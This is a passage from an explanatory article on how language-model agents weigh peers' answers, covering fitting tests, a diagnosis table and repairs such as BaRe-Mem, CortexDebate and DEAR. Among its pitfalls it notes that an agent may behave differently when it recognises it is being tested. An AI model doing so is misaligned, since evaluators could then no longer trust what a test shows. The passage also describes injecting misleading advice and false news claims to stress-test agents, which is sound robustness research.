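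Adding a free parameter never worsens a model's fit to the data, so the models should be compared on questions not used for fitting. For example, suppose the agent gives peer evidence half its proper weight and the experimenter fits only λ. The best fit is a λ of about 0.35, which predicts following rates of 41%, 50% and 63% instead of the true 23%, 33% and 52%. Fitting only the noise makes a steady bias look like erratic choice. On 300 new decisions, 100 per peer, fitting w as well should improve the log-likelihood by about 15, which is strong evidence for the bias.

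The comparison should include a fixed following rate for each agent, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a fixed rate predicted new bluffs at least as well as quantal response did. It should also include peers with a reliability that wasn't used in the fit, such as 90%. An agent that has only learned a habit for each familiar peer will probably not follow the predicted curve at the new reliability.

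### From result to repair

The table assumes that the experimenter has allowed for errors in the measured reliabilities, which can make a faultless agent look biased.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses at its own accuracy and follows better peers more | Sensible discounting, perhaps with noise | None, or a vote over several runs if the curve is shallow |
| Changes its answer as often without peers | Instability | A vote over several runs, or a lower temperature |
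| Misstates a peer's reliability after seeing the record | Wrong belief about the peer | A clearer record or a reliability memory |
| States the reliability correctly but follows all peers equally | Failure to use the belief | Have the agent rate peers first, or weight the answers outside the agent |
| Crosses too high and overstates its own accuracy | Overconfidence | Show the agent its own record |
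| Crosses too high with accurate confidence | Too little weight on peers | Weight the answers outside the agent |
| Crosses too low | Too much weight on peers, or too little on its own view | Have it answer first, and choose which peers it reads |
| Treats known copies as new answers | Failure to allow for shared evidence | Remove copies before the agent reads them |
| Responds differently to the same text under another name | Label effect | Remove names but keep track records |

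Several rows can apply to one agent. Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight, but seeing its own first answer made it more resistant to that advice. Hiding that answer without correcting the weight would have made Gemma even easier to sway.

Removing copies worked in an experiment close to real use. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. With straightforward copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the lies, down from at least 57%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 to 10 percentage points depending on the model. Text similarity alone caught none of the copies that language models had reworded, so the researchers also compared the names in each report.

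### A memory of who was right

A reliability memory records how often each peer has been right so that an agent can decide how much to rely on that peer. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) built one for a central model with six advisers. After someone checks an adviser's answer, the memory updates its estimate of how reliable that adviser is on similar questions. It measures similarity using the central model's internal activations, so an adviser can have a high estimate in science and a low one in language tasks. An adviser with no record starts at 50%.

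The memory uses these estimates to reduce the central model's attention to the less reliable advisers' text and to determine whether the model should consult anyone. The model consults its advisers only when the best one's estimated reliability is above the break-even point that Kawada and Kellis derived. This point is higher for a model that does well alone. The memory uses checked answers to estimate how much good advice helps the model and how much bad advice harms it.

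Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advice with fluent wrong answers. On the harder set of tasks, accuracy was as follows:

| Central model | Misleading advice | Alone | With all advice | With BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| | 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| | 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |
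| Phi-4 | 0% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 85% |
| | 50% | 63.4% | 57.9% | 66.8% | 71% |
| | 100% | 63.4% | 48.3% | 65.0% | 18% |

The option of consulting nobody was essential because adjusting attention only ranks the advisers against one another, so the best of a bad group still gets full attention. When the researchers removed the option, accuracy on these tasks eventually fell below that of the model working alone.

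The memory produced clear gains with checked answers to only about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total. Feng and colleagues also used it to choose a worker for each part of a larger task, and the workers completed more tasks this way than under a rule based on their past successes.

BaRe-Mem requires someone to check some answers, and it needs access to the model's activations and attention, which commercial services rarely give. A developer without that access could write the records into the prompt, although small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* barely responded to stated reliabilities. BaRe-Mem also scores each adviser separately, so it cannot directly detect when two advisers share their errors.

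### Answering before reading peers

If peers sway an agent before it has thought about a question, having it work out its own answer first may help. Batra and colleagues found that many changes in debate happened before the agent wrote any new reasoning, so telling it to rethink after reading may come too late. In Bui's experiment, writing down claims and confidence before reading a complaint cut the share of spoiled reports from 55% to 12%.

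*Free-MAD* (2025) goes further by prompting each agent to set out its own reasoning, identify specific errors in the others' reasoning, and keep its own conclusion if it can't tell whether they are right. The prompt also forbids the agent to adopt an answer because the majority supports it. That rule is useful when peers copy one another but harmful when they don't. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer to a two-option question, and four independent peers, each right 80% of the time, all choose the other option. The agent's answer then has only a 0.6% chance of being right, so it should switch even if it doesn't find their reasoning convincing.

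Answering first can also make an agent discount its peers too much, because it then sees an answer under its own name. Kumaran and colleagues found that this alone made Gemma much more resistant to advice. One possible solution is to have the agent answer first, then have a fresh copy choose between that answer and the peers' answers with the names removed. The copy would need to know how reliable each answer's source was. This combination is still a proposal, and comparing it with each part alone would show whether both are necessary.

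### Choosing which peers to read

Another repair limits which answers an agent sees. In Sun, Zhao and colleagues' *CortexDebate* (2025), each agent reads answers only from peers with above-average trust scores. A peer's score rises with its expected ability (based on model size and amount of training data), its stated confidence and how much its answers differ from the reader's. With five different small models, the method raised accuracy by up to 12 percentage points over other methods on one dataset and shortened the text an agent had to read by up to 71%.

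*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) retested the method with three copies of Qwen3-8B and found less consistent gains. The method averaged 63.5% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate, but 67.2% on general questions, compared with 65.5%. Copies of one model have the same size and training data, so the score can rank them only by features such as confidence and disagreement, neither of which measures whether a copy was right.

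The retest was part of an evaluation of DEAR, a system that learns which peers each agent should read. One small network chooses the peers based on how similar the agents' answers and reasoning are, and another adjusts each agent's sampling temperature. Training rewards both networks when the group's final answer is correct. DEAR averaged 72.3% on mathematics and 73.7% on general questions. A vote over 16 independent answers from one model scored 66.6% and 66.9% and used more tokens.

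The researchers also measured what happened when one agent disagreed with a majority:

| Dataset | Method | Right agents that adopted a wrong majority answer | Wrong agents that adopted a right majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Ordinary debate | 51% | 74% |
| | DEAR | 18% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA | Ordinary debate | 42% | 79% |
| | DEAR | 18% | 87% |

DEAR reduced harmful changes and increased helpful ones. Making agents more stubborn would have reduced both, as Hao and colleagues' instruction to resist did, so DEAR did more than discourage agents from following their peers. Removing peer selection reduced accuracy the most. But the comparison included no agents that revised their answers alone, so some of the improvement may come from better reconsideration rather than better use of peers.

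### What can defeat the tests

An agent may not believe the record it is given. Suppose the prompt describes a peer as 95% reliable, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that the record is invented and the peer is right only 60% of the time. It then expects the peer to be right 77.5% of the time. With λ = 1, it will follow that peer 46% of the time, instead of the 83% expected if it believed the record, and will appear to underrate good evidence. Asking for its belief may not reveal the doubt, since it could repeat the stated 95%. A safer record includes the past questions, the peer's answers and the correct answers, so that the agent can check them.

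Such doubts are often justified. Kumaran and colleagues' adviser was fictional and was made to disagree whatever the right answer was. A model certain of its answer had good reason to distrust a supposedly infallible adviser that contradicted it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* described some sources as 90% reliable, but those sources gave a wrong answer every time. An agent that has learned how these experiments work could sensibly ignore such a description. To avoid this, a test should use a peer whose accuracy matches its stated record, including on the test questions.

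An agent may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. It may treat a peer's stated reliability as a probability exercise and calculate the correct answer, yet ignore the same information when reviewing a contract. Or it may suspect that the peer's answer is a trap. Experimenters can reduce this problem by using real disagreements from ordinary tasks and varying only the record that accompanies them. If the curve from those tasks differs from the curve in an obvious test, the ordinary tasks are the better guide. Similar curves are reassuring, but the agent may still have recognised both as tests.

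Finally, a peer's reliability can vary from question to question. Suppose three peers have overall records of 60%, 80% and 95% but are equally good at the subject in the test. An agent that knows this should follow them equally often, so its curve would be as flat as that of an agent that can't tell good peers from bad ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) offers a way to study how far an agent carries trust from one subject to another. It gives invented informants a controlled accuracy record, then varies the subject of their claims.

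With scripted peers, the experimenter can choose at random which questions each peer gets wrong, so that a peer's reliability doesn't vary by subject. But real peers make more mistakes in some subjects than in others, so an agent that has learned to recognise those subjects may do worse in this test than in practice.
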